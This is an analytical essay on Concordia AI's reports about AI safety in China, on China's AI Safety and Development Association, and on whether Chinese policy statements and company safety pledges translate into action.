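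Elmgren and Guest went through selected English-language sources, then searched in Chinese on Google, Sogou and government websites. The English sources included Concordia AI's 2023 and 2024 reports and its newsletter, a series on Chinese AI regulation by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and a book chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang. The reports therefore helped produce the list of candidate organisations, but Elmgren and Guest then applied their own test. An organisation had to perform at least one core function of a safety institute and be part of the Chinese government or closely linked to it.

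That test excluded most university and company research groups. For those, Elmgren and Guest recommended Concordia AI's databases of safety research and evaluations, citing the 2024 edition. They also cited that edition for the fact that the National Natural Science Foundation of China has some grant programmes relevant to AI safety. In these notes, the reports serve as a search tool, further reading and a source of facts. For English versions of Chinese rules, they instead used translators such as China Law Translate and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

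Elmgren and Guest recommended five organisations:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the standards committee TC260
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute

Four months later, China launched its counterpart to the safety institutes, a network of existing bodies. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Tsinghua were all members. This is some evidence that the list was good, although all four were prominent enough that any careful search would probably have found them.

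Some of the evidence for the list came from Concordia AI's own activities. The paper recommended CAICT partly because of a project to collect good practices in managing frontier risks, and its source for the project is a March 2024 notice in which Concordia AI and CAICT jointly asked for submissions. To show that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory was worried about severe risks, the paper cited a speech that Concordia AI had posted on YouTube. It also credited the Tsinghua institute with a session on advanced AI safety at its December 2023 forum, probably the session that Concordia AI chaired. All of this evidence is public, but the paper is not a fully independent check on Concordia AI's picture of the field because it relies on that evidence.

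The third edition appears in the references of Zhang and colleagues, who wrote about how China could prepare for AI emergencies.

Elmgren and Guest wrote partly for government bodies, so material from the reports went into advice intended for officials. Neither paper shows whether a government, legislature or advisory commission has cited the series directly.

### The International AI Safety Report

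Concordia AI has a more direct connection to a report that governments requested. After the Bletchley summit, the governments that attended asked Bengio to lead a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Ng is listed as a contributor to the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). She is also one of 24 members of the writing group for the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, but the writers control the content and make no policy recommendations.

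Ng's position shows that the people running this project valued her expertise, not that they used Concordia AI's reports. The 2026 edition's chapter on risk management discusses Chinese policy and company pledges, but none of the roughly 300 works in the corresponding part of the reference list is a *State of AI Safety in China* report. Bengio and colleagues cited the industry alliance's own text for the December 2024 pledges and a Chinese trade news site for a later version. They cited the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, for China's revised AI safety governance framework. They also listed a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Sheehan and Scott Singer on how China views AI risks. Singer is also in the writing group.

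A team that includes people who read Chinese policy documents professionally has less need for an English survey to find them. Ng may also have contributed what she knew from working on the reports without citing them. Either way, the references would not show her influence on the text.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025. The most detailed account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. Its main text mentions Concordia AI once, as Ng's employer and an organisation that had begun convening safety discussions in China, and does not name the reports. The paper describes the same rise in safety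 research as the 2024 edition and uses one of the same examples, SALAD-Bench. This overlap is poor evidence of borrowing, because the benchmark comes from a public paper that specialists would know.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test models itself, though several of its members do. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published just before the launch event, noted that the website was only in English and that it was unclear who, if anyone, led the group. Four months later, Singer and colleagues still could not find a Chinese version of the site.

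The name also differs by language, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggested that this might reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development the priority at home.

The people behind CnAISDA make it harder to dismiss. They include Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who told the 2024 Shanghai conference that people would be "eliminated" by more powerful AI if they did nothing. Also involved are Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council who runs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. These experts had been pressing for a Chinese institute since the British and American ones appeared, and in 2024 rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. A document circulated at the Paris launch called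 for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. This distinction also helps in reading Concordia AI's reports, because counting expert statements, research papers and official documents can show that concern is spreading among specialists without showing how much of it the leadership shares.

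Experts on both sides who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. In an op-ed on CnAISDA's launch, Fu disputed Bengio's warnings about releasing the most capable models openly. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Many leading developers of open models are Chinese, so a shared commitment to safety would not settle whether to release the most capable models openly, which is one of the most important practical questions between the two countries.

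### Whether policy language affects conduct

The hopeful reading of China's record is that concern about AI's risks is followed by action. The Carnegie Council's summary of its podcast with Tse and Ng gave a strong version of this view, stating that the Chinese government and AI community were well aware of the risks "and are working to tackle them". Singer and colleagues added evidence from China's top leadership. The official account of the Politburo's study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. A month earlier, China's ambassador in Washington had compared AI to Pandora's box and urged cooperation with the United States.

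One of the sceptics' two objections is about motive. Bill Drexel, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, suggested in 2023 that talks on AI safety might help Beijing gain time. This is hard to test by looking at diplomacy, because a government would attend the talks whether it wanted to delay its rivals or feared catastrophe. Domestic action that required some sacrifice, such as a rule that stopped a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, would be better evidence. CnAISDA has no power to stop a release. According to Elmgren and Guest, the Cyberspace Administration of China does, because companies need its review before they offer generative AI to the public. But it is also the country's main online censor, and its reviews concentrate on political content.

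The word "safety" is itself ambiguous. Sheehan, whom Elmgren and Guest cite, found that when the Communist Party spoke of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, it had historically meant national security and control over the technology more than the technical safety of models. Safety tests can be ambiguous too. BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, has a category for safety and values. Some of its tests would make sense to a British or American institute, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks or reveals private information, while others check whether it damages the national image or slanders the party. A count of Chinese safety evaluations that included both kinds without distinguishing them would overstate the attention to catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's narrower definition of frontier risks avoids part of this problem, but readers who know only that China "tests for AI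 safety" could still be misled.

The other objection is that Chinese companies have not kept their promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed then, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in February 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers by the same three people who wrote the Carnegie paper, reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it also called worldwide compliance patchy.

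The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is consistent with this. Its table of early frameworks from companies that signed in Seoul covers twelve developers, none of them Chinese. The table may be incomplete, but it includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that publishing such a framework was not just an American practice that Chinese companies had no reason to follow.

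Companies that have a framework also may not follow it. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their own frameworks, and cited a study that had found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. Outsiders can see that Chinese signatories were behind on publication, but how they compare with foreign companies in practice is much less clear.

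The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was harsher in the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, which gave both Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades. But it cautioned that its scoring rewarded self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that Chinese companies relied less on self-governance because China already regulated advanced AI.

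The caveat is reasonable and may explain why DeepSeek discloses little, but it does not explain why Zhipu AI had not published something it had explicitly promised. Regulation can replace self-governance only where it covers the same risks. According to Singer and colleagues, the safety assessments that China's 2023 rules require from generative AI providers are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. A company could therefore satisfy its regulator without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

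Singer and colleagues had proposed judging CnAISDA's domestic influence by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference of July 2025, and by whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, and CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session devoted to AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The conference also issued an action plan for global AI governance with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI noted that it was unclear how the plan would be implemented.

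Companies at the conference also repeated the industry commitments of December 2024 under CnAISDA's name. The new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed the original version but not the new one. AI Frontiers suggested watching whether developers comply with what they have signed, and did not treat DeepSeek's absence as proof of bad faith.

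Singer and colleagues argued that China's leadership may come to see homegrown systems as the more immediate danger, because Chinese companies now build models near the frontier and most Chinese users cannot easily get foreign ones. A serious accident could then quickly turn the leadership's attention from growth to risk. This plausible argument could still favour the optimists, but it is a prediction about how the government would behave after an accident. So far, there is good evidence that Chinese experts are concerned, but little that their concern has affected the most capable Chinese models.

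### Concordia AI as observer and participant

Concordia AI has both described this dispute and helped create some of the evidence in it. The risk management framework it published with Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025 is one of the strongest examples of a Chinese developer taking frontier risks seriously. AI Frontiers cited the framework, along with results from frontier risk tests, as work that builds on global best practice.

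Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) is a similar case. Three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI wrote the 2026 framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The project may bring the company closer to what it promised in Seoul, but the company is not bound to follow the framework because its employees helped write it. If a later edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* counts the framework as progress by Z.AI, Concordia AI will be assessing its own work.

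This concern about Concordia AI's two roles is an inference from its projects, and none of these policy researchers raised it. Persuading a developer to write down its risk thresholds is still an achievement, even if Concordia AI also reports it. But the resulting document is not independent confirmation of the trend that Concordia AI describes.

Some of the researchers who cite Concordia AI also have ties to it or to one another. Elmgren and Guest thanked Gabriel Wagner for feedback on their 2024 paper, and by July 2026 he was writing for Concordia AI's newsletter. They also thanked Singer, who later wrote with them and served alongside Ng on the international report. The Carnegie Endowment, which published the CnAISDA paper, co-hosted a closed workshop with Concordia AI the following month. Such ties are normal in a small field, and the CnAISDA paper reaches unflattering conclusions about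 Chinese policy. Still, several of the most relevant publications come from one overlapping group of specialists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Concordia AI answers doubts about its independence mainly through the disclosure about consulting and funding in its 2024 edition. In the 2026 framework it again called itself independent, and said it aimed both to realise AI's benefits and to prepare for catastrophic risks. These statements cover money and control, but not the interest any organisation has in the success of its own projects, or its need for continued access to the companies and officials it writes about.

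The choice of sources raises another problem, though this too is an inference. A survey of AI safety collects the passages in which officials and companies mention safety. Readers see much less of the larger body of Chinese documents that promote AI without mentioning catastrophic risk, so they cannot easily judge how much weight the safety passages carry. Concordia AI partly corrected for this by reporting that the policies of China's main AI hubs were aimed primarily at faster development. But the 2024 *State of AI Safety in China* opens with the claim that the "relevance and quality" of frontier safety research had risen substantially, which goes further than its evidence. The papers' topics support the claim about relevance, but the evidence on quality was mostly about researchers' earlier awards and citations, not the new papers.

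Concordia AI also publishes findings that weaken the optimistic case, which is the best evidence against a charge of selective reporting. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of its newsletter, summarised a major state-affiliated think tank's safety report, which acknowledged the risk of losing control over artificial general intelligence but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance. The think tank had also tested AI coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI pointed out that China's official white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI's other possible uses in weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

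The think tank ranked loss of control so low because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. Many people outside China hold the same view, and it is different from indifference. An institution that thinks a danger is distant has more reason to change its priorities when new evidence arrives than one that raises the subject only for diplomatic advantage.
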